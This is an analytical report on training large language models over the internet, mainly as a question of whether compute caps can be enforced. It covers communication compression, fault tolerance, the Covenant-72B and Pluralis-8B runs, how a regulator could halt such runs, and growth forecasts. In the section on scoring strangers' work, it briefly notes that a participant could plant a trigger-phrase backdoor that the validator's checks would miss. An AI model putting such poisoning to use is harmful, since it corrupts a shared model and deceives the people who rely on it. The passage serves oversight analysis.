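In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet and reported compression of more than 146-fold. Of every 4,096 entries, a replica sends 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for sending all 4,096 entries as 32-bit numbers, a ratio of 146. Compared with 16-bit numbers, the ratio would be 73. Because replicas communicated only every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had exchanged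 32-bit gradients at every step.

One message for a model of that size is about 2 gigabytes. A 60-megabit connection could upload it in about four and a half minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for the uncompressed version. Downloading takes longer because each replica fetches the messages of all the others, up to 19 in this run. Lidin and colleagues report only 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with connections limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because at those speeds uploading 2 gigabytes would take about 145 seconds and downloading 38 gigabytes would take about ten minutes. The reported time would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times as fast.

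Each replica's download also grows with the number of replicas. With 1,000 replicas, each would have to download about 2 terabytes per round. A central server could add the messages together first, but replicas select different entries, so the sum would have fewer empty entries and compress less well.

### Coping with breakdowns and mixed hardware

In DiLoCo, all replicas must finish their local steps before any can start the next round, so one slow or broken machine delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever replicas are ready, merges them and sends back the result. It can proceed with a single replica, though it waits briefly for more when there is time. The merge gives more weight to replicas that have processed more data, and no weight to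 a replica that has dropped out until it returns and catches up.

The team tested this by training a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens while simulating chip failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight replicas, the simulated cluster spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that carries on without the broken parts. Models trained in these two ways had almost the same average scores on text benchmarks, at 69.8 and 69.7. The 1.2 million chips were simulated, and the real experiments used thousands at most.

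Another test, on a model with 2 billion parameters, ran half the replicas on one type of Google's TPU chips and half on another. The slowest replicas were 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the team added 10 per cent of artificial variation. The chips were never idle, and the model scored 55.3 on text, against 54.4 when every replica waited for the others. Volunteers' machines vary far more in speed, as they did in SETI@home.

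Replicas could also join partway through. In one experiment the number of replicas rose at times from 4 to 16, and the run finished in 62 per cent of the usual time with the same total compute and similar quality. This would suit a volunteer network, in which people come and go, or a company using spare chips in several places for a few hours at a time.

The central program runs on ordinary processors, so a registry of AI chips would not include the machine that hosts it. But an authority that found that machine could halt the whole run by shutting it down.

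### What extra replicas cost

Charles and colleagues measured how DiLoCo's results change with the size of the model and the number of replicas. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas and an exchange every 30 steps. For each combination they searched for the best settings, such as the learning rate. They then used the patterns they found to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four replicas. Every model except the smallest got about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, shared among all its replicas. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary data-parallel training.

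| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Using more replicas increased the loss, but the increase was smaller for larger models. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with two replicas slightly outperformed ordinary training. DiLoCo with only one replica also outperformed ordinary training, because the momentum step helps even without communication between replicas.

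Differences of 1 per cent look negligible, but loss falls so slowly as compute increases that they can be expensive to make up. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data gives a similar answer:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × R^(0.0116)

To keep the loss constant as the number of replicas R increases, the number of parameters N has to grow in proportion to R^(0.118). At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is proportional to N squared, so it has to grow in proportion to R^(0.236). Training with eight replicas therefore takes 1.6 times as much compute as training with one to reach the same loss.

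Epoch AI then extends the estimate to 10,000 replicas by assuming that each eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. Going from 1 to 10,000 takes about 4.4 eightfold increases, so a network with 10,000 replicas would need about six times (1.5^4.4) the compute of a single cluster to train an equally good model. The fitted formula gives a factor of about 9. The results for the 2.4-billion-parameter model alone, where eight replicas needed only about 1.35 times the compute, give a factor of about 4.

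By Epoch AI's figure, a network that used 1e25 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one a single cluster could train with 1.7e24 FLOP. All 1e25 would count towards a legal limit, so the limit would constrain the network more than it would constrain a company with a large data centre.

The extrapolation covers more than a thousand times as many replicas as Charles and colleagues tested, and another of their findings suggests it may be optimistic. They found that the best total amount of data per step, across all replicas, grew only with about the cube root of the number of replicas. If that held at 10,000 replicas, the total would be about 23 times the best amount for a single replica training alone, and each replica would get less than a four-hundredth of that single-replica amount. Machines with so little work per step would be hard to use efficiently, but giving them more would waste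 compute, as the experiment with 64 replicas seemed to do.

### Splitting one model across machines

So far, every participant has had to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. According to *Streaming DiLoCo*, ordinary training stores three 32-bit numbers per parameter and DiLoCo stores five, or 20 bytes. A graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory could therefore hold a model with at most 800 million parameters, unless it moved some of the numbers elsewhere.

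The alternative is to give each machine a few consecutive layers of the model. Each machine receives intermediate results, called activations, from the machine that holds the preceding layers, processes them and passes the output on. The corrections travel back along the same chain. SWARM, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues introduced in 2023, arranges machines this way over the internet. According to Epoch AI, this is practical because doubling the width of a model's layers quadruples the computing each machine does per token but only doubles the size of its messages. Machines training larger models therefore spend relatively less time communicating.

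Even so, the link can be far too slow. In a model like Covenant-72B, each layer is 8,192 numbers wide and has roughly 0.9 billion parameters. If every machine holds one layer, it sends 8,192 numbers forward and 8,192 back for each token, or about 262,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A 60-megabit-per-second upload can carry 229 tokens a second, which limits the machine to about 1.2e12 FLOP/s, while an H100 can do over 300 times as much.

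Pluralis Research, a start-up, shrinks these messages up to 100-fold by restricting the activations to a small set of patterns that take far fewer numbers to describe. In the example, that would raise the useful speed to about 1.2e14 FLOP/s, a sizeable fraction of what a data-centre chip achieves. The company has used the technique to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

Splitting the model across machines also means fewer replicas. If 100 machines share each replica, 10,000 machines make up only 100 replicas, and Epoch AI's rule would put the penalty at about 2.5 rather than 6. But the machines then have to exchange data within every step. If the only machine holding a layer drops out, its whole chain stops, so a network needs spare machines for every part of the model.

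No participant in such a network needs to have the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme meant to guarantee that none can obtain it, so that the participants can charge for the model's use and recover their costs. Without the scheme, a participant who kept leaving and rejoining under new names might collect every part over time. Neighbouring machines regularly scramble their weights with a random matrix, T. One multiplies its output weights by T and the other multiplies its input weights by the inverse of T. The two changes cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but parts taken at different times no longer fit together.

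The Pluralis team tested this on existing models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Ten thousand rounds of scrambling left perplexity practically unchanged, and scrambling every 30 seconds slowed training by 1.6 per cent. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched set by further training needed at least 60 per cent as many tokens as training from scratch.

An authority that seized one participant's computer would get only a fragment of the model, which would be little use for finding out what the model can do. But the model would work only while the network did, so an authority could disable it by breaking up the network. An authority can't disable a model this way once a developer has posted the weights online.

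### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

Developers usually follow the main training run with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts often takes more chip time than learning from them, because the model produces text one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each token, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

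Generating text can be split among machines almost as easily as SETI@home's work was. Each machine can write its attempts without communicating with the others and only has to send back the text. At 4 bytes per token, an attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in about 5 milliseconds.

The machines do need updated weights from time to time. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the weights are about 64 gigabytes and take 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. Epoch AI explains that asynchronous reinforcement learning lets the machines keep working in the meantime with an older version of the model, typically two to five updates behind. If all attempts at a problem score equally, the system can learn nothing from them and can discard them, which makes generation an even larger share of the work. In INTELLECT-2, a run organised by Prime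 Intellect, the scattered machines that generated text used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

This method has limits as a way around a cap. The machines that generate text need enough memory to hold the model. Those that update the weights still need fast links or one of the methods above, though a smaller cluster will do. The organiser also has to start from a capable model that is already trained, as INTELLECT-2 did with QwQ-32B. Under the EU's counting rules, the compute volunteers use to generate text would probably still count toward the total.

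### From the laboratory to a frontier run

The largest Google experiment described here, measured by compute, tested Decoupled DiLoCo on 1 trillion tokens and used about 3e22 FLOP. That is less than a third of the EU's lowest threshold and less than 1/300 of its threshold for systemic risk. Covenant-72B used more, nearly 5e23 FLOP. Model size may be the smaller obstacle, because Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's penalty shrinks as models grow.

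The lack of tests with many replicas is a more serious gap. Most of the experiments used between 2 and 8 replicas, SparseLoCo's went up to 32, and Covenant-72B allowed at most 20 to contribute in each round. The only test with 64 replicas used a model with 150 million parameters and showed almost no benefit from using that many. This evidence is therefore much more reliable for an organisation with a few large sites than for a network of thousands of volunteers. The organisation would need only a handful of replicas, and the methods perform best in that range.

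The Google experiments were also easier in some ways than training over the internet. Their impressive figures for slow links and breakdowns come largely from simulations. A single organisation ran every replica, so nobody had a reason to cheat. In DiLoCo, a false pseudo-gradient enters the average unchecked and alters everyone's copy of the model. Decoupled DiLoCo gives more weight to replicas that report having processed more data, so a dishonest participant could gain influence by exaggerating. Organisers who admit strangers have had to add their own checks.

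Epoch AI thinks there are enough techniques to keep bandwidth from limiting decentralised training any time soon, though it expects some to fail at scale or in combination. SparseLoCo shows, for example, that selecting the largest entries and using momentum each worked alone but did badly together. Training a frontier model on home computers would mean splitting it across small machines, compressing two kinds of message, tolerating constant dropouts and catching cheats, and none of these experiments has done all four at once.

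## Models trained over the internet so far

Several groups have trained language models over the internet from start to finish. The largest of these runs, Covenant-72B, ended in March 2026 and used about 4.8e23 FLOP. Pluralis-8B ran in May and June 2026 on much cheaper graphics cards and used about a twentieth as much compute. Both accepted computing power from strangers, but they also depended on a few identifiable companies and machines that a government could have acted against.

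The table estimates training compute with the short formula, C ≈ 6PD. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Hardware | Who could join | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | Up to 14 nodes | 8 H100s per node | Invited | 32.7 |
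| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | – | – | Invited | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | At least 70, up to 20 per round | At least 8 B200s per node | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6e22 | 330 nodes, about 60 at a time | Mostly single graphics cards | Anyone who passed admission checks | – |

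Consilience and Covenant-72B both exceeded the EU's threshold of 1e23 FLOP for general-purpose models. All four models used less than a twentieth of the compute set as the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### The first runs

Early projects either chose their participants or kept their models small. Lidin and colleagues cite a 2021 project by Michael Diskin and colleagues that accepted only approved contributors. Macrocosmos instead used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for work on AI. Participants competed for payment by producing better language models, which Macrocosmos claims beat Falcon-7B, a state-backed model of the time. Bittensor is divided into "subnets", each devoted to one task. The team that later trained Covenant-72B ran Subnet 3, starting with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*.

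Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 showed in 2024 that DiLoCo worked between continents. At its peak, the run used 112 H100s across 14 nodes. The nodes trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were idle for 18 per cent of the time. The model scored 32.7 on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that had trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7.

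Consilience, from the Psyche Foundation, was four times the size of INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU. It also scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on the other six tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. They had a competing model of their own, and they tested the model from Consilience's first run. Its training data included a good deal of computer code and text in many languages, which would help little on these tests. The low scores therefore do not show that slow connections were to blame.

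INTELLECT-2, the reinforcement-learning run described earlier, is weak evidence that such training improves a model. Kryś and colleagues cite benchmark results in which it seemed to do slightly worse than the model it started from. They add that the cause might be a flaw common to this kind of reinforcement learning and unrelated to the spread-out hardware.

Kryś and colleagues estimate that investors had put about $145 million into the field's best-known start-ups by mid-2025. At that time, Prime Intellect said it aimed to train models as capable as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. Covenant-72B, released several months after that date, resembled a model from 2023.

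### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was the first large permissionless run, meaning anyone could join without prior approval, but the hardware requirement excluded almost everyone. Each node needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips with a 16-bit peak speed of about 2.25e15 FLOP/s each. An H100's peak is about 0.99e15 FLOP/s, so a node with eight B200s matched about 18 H100s, and the 20 such nodes that could contribute to each round matched about 360.

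BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections. The connections may have been no faster than a good home line, but a server with eight B200s is data-centre hardware. The run therefore provides evidence about what owners or renters of such hardware can do together, but very little about what volunteers like those who joined Folding@home could do.

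At least 70 different participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 nodes were active at a time and 16.9 of them contributed to each round. The organisers kept more nodes active than they needed so that a spare could replace any that dropped out. Each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the run's 6,190 rounds come to about 91 days.

Lidin and colleagues give the "compute utilization" as 94.5 per cent, but they mean the share of time that the chips spent computing. The share of peak speed was much lower. In each round a node trained on 30 batches of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 11.8 million tokens. Using the short formula:

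6 × 72.7e9 × 11.8e6 ≈ 5.1e18 FLOP per round

5.1e18 FLOP ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 4.1e15 FLOP/s

Eight B200s have a combined peak of 1.8e16 FLOP/s, so utilisation was about 22 per cent, which is within the usual range for language models but near the bottom.

At the same pace, the network would have passed 1e24 FLOP, the strictest proposed cap in the earlier table, after about 190 days. A group of this size could therefore exceed that cap by training for about twice as long, without recruiting anyone else.

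Fewer nodes took part than the organisers had planned for, so the run needed longer to process all its data. The organisers had set the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, to fall steadily during training. Because of the delay, they held it constant for 13,500 steps partway through. Later, when progress stalled, they reduced the size of the shared update by about a third. A small team was still making decisions that every node had to follow, even though strangers supplied the chips.

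#### How good the model is

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, slightly higher than the 65.6 of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B also took less compute to train than Llama 2 70B, which used about 8.4e23 FLOP. But Llama 2 70B did better on five of the seven tests in the comparison, including HellaSwag (84.3 against 80.6), in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

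The lead on MMLU came entirely from the last stage of training, when the organisers switched from ordinary web text to a selected mixture with more instructions, code and mathematics. This mixture made up about 1.3 per cent of the training data, but it raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Developers with a single data centre use the same technique, so the comparison with a 2023 model that may not have had such a stage somewhat favours Covenant-72B.

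K2 might be a fairer comparison. It is an openly documented model with 65 billion parameters that its developers trained in a conventional cluster on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 5.5e23 FLOP, and it scored 65.5 on MMLU. Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and did worse on the other four. The two models differ in their data and settings as well as their hardware, but there is no sign that training over the internet lowered Covenant-72B's quality much at this size.

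The result is still far from the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 80 times as much compute.

### How to score work from strangers

In an open run, a participant might copy someone else's update, try to damage the model, or send random numbers to collect a reward without doing any training. Checking the work by repeating each job on a second machine, as SETI@home did, would double the computation. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, in which a machine with a copy of the model, called a validator, tests how each update affects the model.

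The validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies one participant's update and measures the loss again. The more the update lowers the loss, the better its score. Testing every update thoroughly would take too long, so the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking, similar to chess ratings. It also runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date. The validator then selects the updates that will count and announces them to the network.

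To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant particular pieces of the training data. An honest update should help most on the data that its sender trained on. Suppose the updates from two participants, A and B, have these effects:

| Participant | Fall in loss on assigned data | Fall in loss on other data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.006 | Positive score |
| B | 0.006 | 0.009 | Negative score |

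Participant B's update improves the model, but it helps more on text that B wasn't assigned than on text that B was assigned. B has probably copied another participant's update or ignored the assignment, so the validator gives the update a negative score. Before averaging the selected updates, the nodes also scale down any unusually large ones so that no single participant can dominate the result.

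These checks worked well enough for the run to produce a competent model. They are weaker against a careful attacker, who could submit an update that lowers the loss on ordinary text but also teaches the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears. A test on small samples of ordinary text would probably miss that. The system also relies on an honest validator, since whoever controls the validator decides whose work enters the model and who gets paid.

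The scoring system matters for enforcement because someone has to run a machine that holds the whole model, download the updates and publish the scores, and not everyone can do this. If that machine stops, the participants no longer know which updates to merge.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B is better evidence than Covenant-72B of what small machines can do. Pluralis Research trained it over 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026 (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Agora, the company's training system, splits the model by layers into stages and compresses the messages between them. Machines that held the same stage averaged 5 per cent of their weights in the background every 20 steps, so that their copies did not drift too far apart.

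The short formula gives the run's compute:

6 × 8.6e9 × 500e9 ≈ 2.6e22 FLOP

Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08e22 operations. The formula leaves out operations that could add about 16 per cent for texts of 4,096 tokens, which could explain most of the gap between its estimate and the measurement. Both figures are less than a third of the EU's lowest threshold.

#### Who took part

Over the whole run, 176 operators contributed 330 nodes, with about 60 connected at a time. A node needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis excluded the most powerful data-centre chips to test the system under difficult conditions.

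Avraham and colleagues call the nodes "predominantly consumer GPUs", which is only loosely true. Two Nvidia gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55 per cent of nodes over the whole run. The rest were workstation cards and L40S cards, which Nvidia makes for data centres. By late June the L40S was the most common card, and gaming cards had fallen to about 40 per cent of connected machines. The median node had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times what a gaming computer has, so many participants were probably using servers, perhaps rented ones.

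Demand exceeded the number of places, but it was small compared with demand for the volunteer projects. Computers at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and those at 208 of the addresses got in at least once. Pluralis turned away 99.98 per cent of 3.3 million requests, mostly because the run was full, but a single computer often sent thousands of requests.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. The first and last stages, which ran only on its machines, accounted for 30 per cent of the network's peak speed. It ran 4 of the roughly 16 machines in each of the five middle stages. Its machines in the first and last stages averaged 504 teraFLOP/s, the speed that Avraham and colleagues list for the RTX PRO 6000. If its machines in the middle stages were equally fast, the company provided about 56 per cent of the network's peak speed.

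The whole network peaked at 39,749 teraFLOP/s, or about 40 H100-equivalents. By that estimate, the roughly 60 outside machines contributed about 18 of those 40, no more than a single Covenant-72B node. At this pace, reaching 1e24 FLOP would take about four years.

#### What it cost to use scattered machines

The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Per unit of peak speed, that was 63 per cent of what an H100 cluster achieves on a similar model. A cluster with the same total speed would have finished in about 22 days, but the run took 40, including an initial period when only Pluralis's own machines took part.

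This result is impressive given that machines joined and left throughout training. Avraham and colleagues recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A new machine first downloaded the current weights for its stage, which were out of date by the time they arrived. It then spent 400 steps receiving averaged weights and another 100 processing data before its own weights were included in the average. Around step 40,000, a large group of machines left at once. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

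The final loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compared the first 27,000 steps with a run of the same model in a conventional cluster, which did slightly better. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison does not measure any harm from it. In a test with a model of about 1 billion parameters, compression made no visible difference over roughly 10,000 steps. The researchers wanted to demonstrate the system and did not try to produce a leading model.

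Pluralis dealt with untrustworthy participants mainly by screening machines before they joined. A server called the Authorizer checked each machine's hardware and connection, and whether it was running an unmodified copy of the company's software. It then issued a signed credential that other machines could verify for themselves. The credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a participant by declining to renew one. These checks help against careless participants, but a determined participant has full control of their own machine and may be able to fake the software check.

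### What has followed, and what remains a claim

Covenant-72B is claimed to be the largest run, but another may have been larger. Two weeks after Covenant-72B was announced, 0G Labs (2026) claimed in a press release that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters with China Mobile in July 2025. The number of parameters alone doesn't show which run used more compute, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. 0G Labs said it had begun to retrain the model in public and promised to release the weights when it finished, while Covenant-72B's weights are already available for anyone to test.

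On 10 April 2026 Sam Dare, founder of Covenant AI, left Bittensor and sold about $10 million worth of TAO, BlockEden.xyz reports. The new organisers of Bittensor's Subnet 3 committed to a much larger training run, with 1 trillion parameters, in mid-to-late May. Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder known as "Const", had promised this on Discord, in a message that TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reproduces.

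The models that have appeared since are far smaller:

- In April the subnet finished a model with 1 billion parameters and started on one with 3.3 billion, according to TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*.
- In June it was working on a model with 24 billion, as TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reported.
- By August a trained model with 10 billion parameters was available for download, with a description in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.
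- A model with 110 billion was also available, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes its weights as random and its training as not yet begun.

The trillion-parameter run remains unconfirmed. The subnet's members now compete to beat the current best model on 10,000 samples of text, instead of training one model together. The winner receives all of the subnet's rewards until someone does better. A regulator would find this arrangement more familiar, since each participant trains an entry separately. But if each winner builds on the previous winner's weights, the compute adds up across many owners, possibly without any of them knowing the total.

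Other announcements from Bittensor are even harder to assess, because they come mainly from enthusiasts. In May, Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* that a developer had demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes over the internet. In June, Victor reported that an early run of Orion, Macrocosmos's 100-billion-parameter model, had achieved over 65 per cent of a data centre's efficiency. Both may be real technical progress, but a demonstration can consist of a few training steps, and neither report shows that anyone has trained a model of that size to completion.

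### Whether anyone could shut down such a run

Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralised training could create a "no off-switch" problem, because a peer-to-peer network can keep running after losing a machine. If participants joined without anyone's approval, checked each other's work and exchanged updates directly, there might be no organiser to hold responsible or server to seize.

They distinguish two kinds of central control that such a network would have to eliminate. One is a server through which all the copies of the model synchronise. The other is an organisation that monitors the machines and tells them what to do. The two runs of 2026 each retained some central control:

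| Task | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting participants | Registration on Bittensor's blockchain | Pluralis's admission server |
| Deciding whose work counts | A validator | Pluralis's admission rules and software |
| Exchanging updates | Storage accounts with Cloudflare | Direct connections, with the averaging done on Pluralis's machines |
| Running the first and last stages | Every participant had the whole model | Only Pluralis |

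Pluralis could have stopped the Pluralis-8B run at once by turning off its 24 machines in the first and last stages, which every piece of training text had to pass through. It could also have refused to renew the participants' credentials. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they hope that later versions will need no central coordination.

Covenant-72B would have been harder to stop permanently. Participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare, a large American company, and posted on the blockchain the location of the updates and a key to read them. Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts. But the participants could have moved elsewhere, because they needed only ordinary online storage for files of about 2 gigabytes, which many companies sell.

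The blockchain would have been harder to replace because it recorded who was taking part and paid them. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* reports that the Opentensor Foundation controls the chain through "proof of authority", which allows only approved machines to add new records. A government with power over the foundation could order it to block a subnet. When Dare left, he called Bittensor's decentralisation "theatre" and accused Steeves of controlling the network. Dare was in a bitter dispute with Steeves, but the foundation's role fits his description.

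The events after Dare's departure support Kryś and colleagues' concern more than the design of either run does. According to BlockEden.xyz, other participants restarted all three of Covenant AI's subnets from the published code, without the company that had built them. The same might have happened if a regulator had shut down Covenant AI. However, nobody was trying to prevent the restart, the payment system was still working, and the subnet went back to much smaller models. Restarting the software is much easier than reassembling dozens of owners of data-centre servers and a team that can train a large model.

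Pluralis's experience suggests that a fully peer-to-peer run, with no central machines, would be slower and less reliable than the runs so far. Pluralis did the averaging on its own computers because an unreliable volunteer could have spoiled a round for everyone. It did let the participants' machines keep a shared directory of who was connected, with no central copy. When outsiders joined, looking up or changing an entry became about nine or ten times slower, and the worst cases took seconds. The run worked despite these delays, so they don't prove that a fully peer-to-peer run would fail.

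Hiding such a run would be harder still. Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain, and Pluralis showed the location and status of participating machines on a public website. Organisers could leave out the website, but they would still have to tell strangers where to connect, and an investigator could join in the same way. An official list of data-centre chip owners would also have helped investigators find Covenant-72B's participants, since 20 nodes needed at least 160 B200s. The list would have missed the gaming cards in Pluralis-8B, which had very little computing power in total.

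An authority that stopped a run would also need to deal with the unfinished model. Lidin and colleagues have published copies of Covenant-72B from several points in its training, under a licence that lets anyone use them. If a government had halted the run after one of these releases, someone else could have continued training from the last published copy. Pluralis's design is supposed to prevent this, because no participant holds the full set of weights. But Pluralis itself ran machines in all seven stages and saved the weights every 500 steps, so a court order to the company could have secured the whole model.

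## Estimates of how large decentralised training could become

To match the largest AI training runs, volunteers and small companies would need about a thousand times more compute than they have ever used, and those runs are still growing. Exceeding a fixed legal limit would take far less. Covenant-72B would have exceeded the strictest proposed cap with about twice its compute, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk with about 20 times its compute. Most published forecasts consider whether decentralised training can catch up with the largest companies. They are fairly reassuring for regulators on that question, but less so on whether it could exceed a fixed limit.

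### Catching up with the frontier

The most detailed forecast is in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, which also covers home connections and Folding@home. The largest decentralised runs at the time had used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5e26, the most of any known model by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about 1,000 times the top of the decentralised range and over 8,000 times the bottom.

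But decentralised runs had grown faster. Their compute had risen 600,000-fold since 2020, which Epoch AI converts to about 20-fold a year, against fivefold a year for the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A 1,000-fold gap between decentralised and frontier training compute would take five years to close. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Newer figures give a slightly later date. Covenant-72B had used 4.8e23 FLOP by March 2026. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it had reached about 1.5e27 FLOP by then, roughly 3,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Closing that gap would take until about the start of 2032.

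The 20-fold rate is the least certain number in the calculation. It is measured from the very small experiments of 2020, when a project could multiply its compute many times over by adding a few machines. A 600,000-fold rise over five full years is only 14-fold a year, and more recent growth is slower still. INTELLECT-1 used 6e22 FLOP in late 2024 and Covenant-72B used eight times as much about 16 months later, which is just under fivefold a year. At that rate decentralised training never catches up, because the compute used for frontier training is growing equally fast.

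Nothing since March has put decentralised training back on the faster trend, which would imply a run of nearly 3e24 FLOP by October 2026. Pluralis-8B was much smaller than Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos's Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, but the company trained it on only 1.1 billion tokens before stopping after two days to save money, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. That took about 6.6e20 FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. The network processed about 9,000 tokens a second, so training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would have taken about seven years. The 107-billion-parameter model that 0G Labs announced was not a record either. 0G describes it as a proof of concept, trained for 4,000 steps on a small set of Wikipedia text over a simulated internet connection.

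The largest data centres have grown since Epoch AI's forecast, which mentioned a site with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s as one of the largest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now lists xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and still estimates that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin as yardsticks

Growth can't continue once a project runs out of machines to recruit, so Epoch AI also looked for an upper limit, using two existing networks as comparisons. Folding@home's peak computing power would, at face value, support a training run of about 2e25 FLOP. Bitcoin's network of independently owned machines is much larger and pays its participants.

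Bitcoin miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error, and whoever succeeds earns new coins. The network's speed is public, at about 943 exahashes (943 billion billion guesses) per second. Epoch AI multiplied this by a cost from IREN, a listed mining company, which told investors in November 2024 that one exahash per second cost $30 million to install:

943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion

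IREN's figure covers the machines, their buildings and their power equipment. Epoch AI rounds the total to $30 billion and estimates that the same money would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt that could carry out a training run of 3e27 FLOP.

Bitcoin mining machines can't train AI models, because their chips only compute hashes. So the comparison with Bitcoin only shows how much money many separate owners will invest when a network rewards them. It also uses the price of new equipment, which may differ a good deal from what miners paid. And Bitcoin miners can work almost independently, unlike machines that train a single model.

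From these yardsticks, Epoch AI concludes that the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that with longer runs as well, training compute could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000. The starting point for the first range is unclear. The analysis lists the largest active network, which trained Covenant-72B, at 9e17 FLOP/s. From that speed, matching Folding@home's peak would take less than a threefold increase, and matching the gigawatt data centre would take an increase of about 330 times. A range of 30 to 3,000 fits a starting speed nearer 1e17 FLOP/s. That is also closer to the network's actual average of 6e16 FLOP/s, based on 4.8e23 FLOP over 91 days of training. Templar Research had launched the run on 12 September 2025, so the average over the whole period since launch was probably lower.

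Epoch AI's estimate that growth at the current rate could last three to six years before reaching these ceilings seems too long. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to six years matches a fourfold annual rate, which is how fast the gap to the frontier closes, and would be right only if the ceilings rose fivefold a year.

The correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. On the faster trend, they would reach the Bitcoin-sized ceiling of 3e27 FLOP in early 2029, when the frontier would be about 1.6e29 FLOP, more than 50 times as much. The Folding@home ceiling is also lower than Epoch AI assumed if Folding@home's peak was worth a few times 1e24 FLOP of training.

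### Passing a fixed limit

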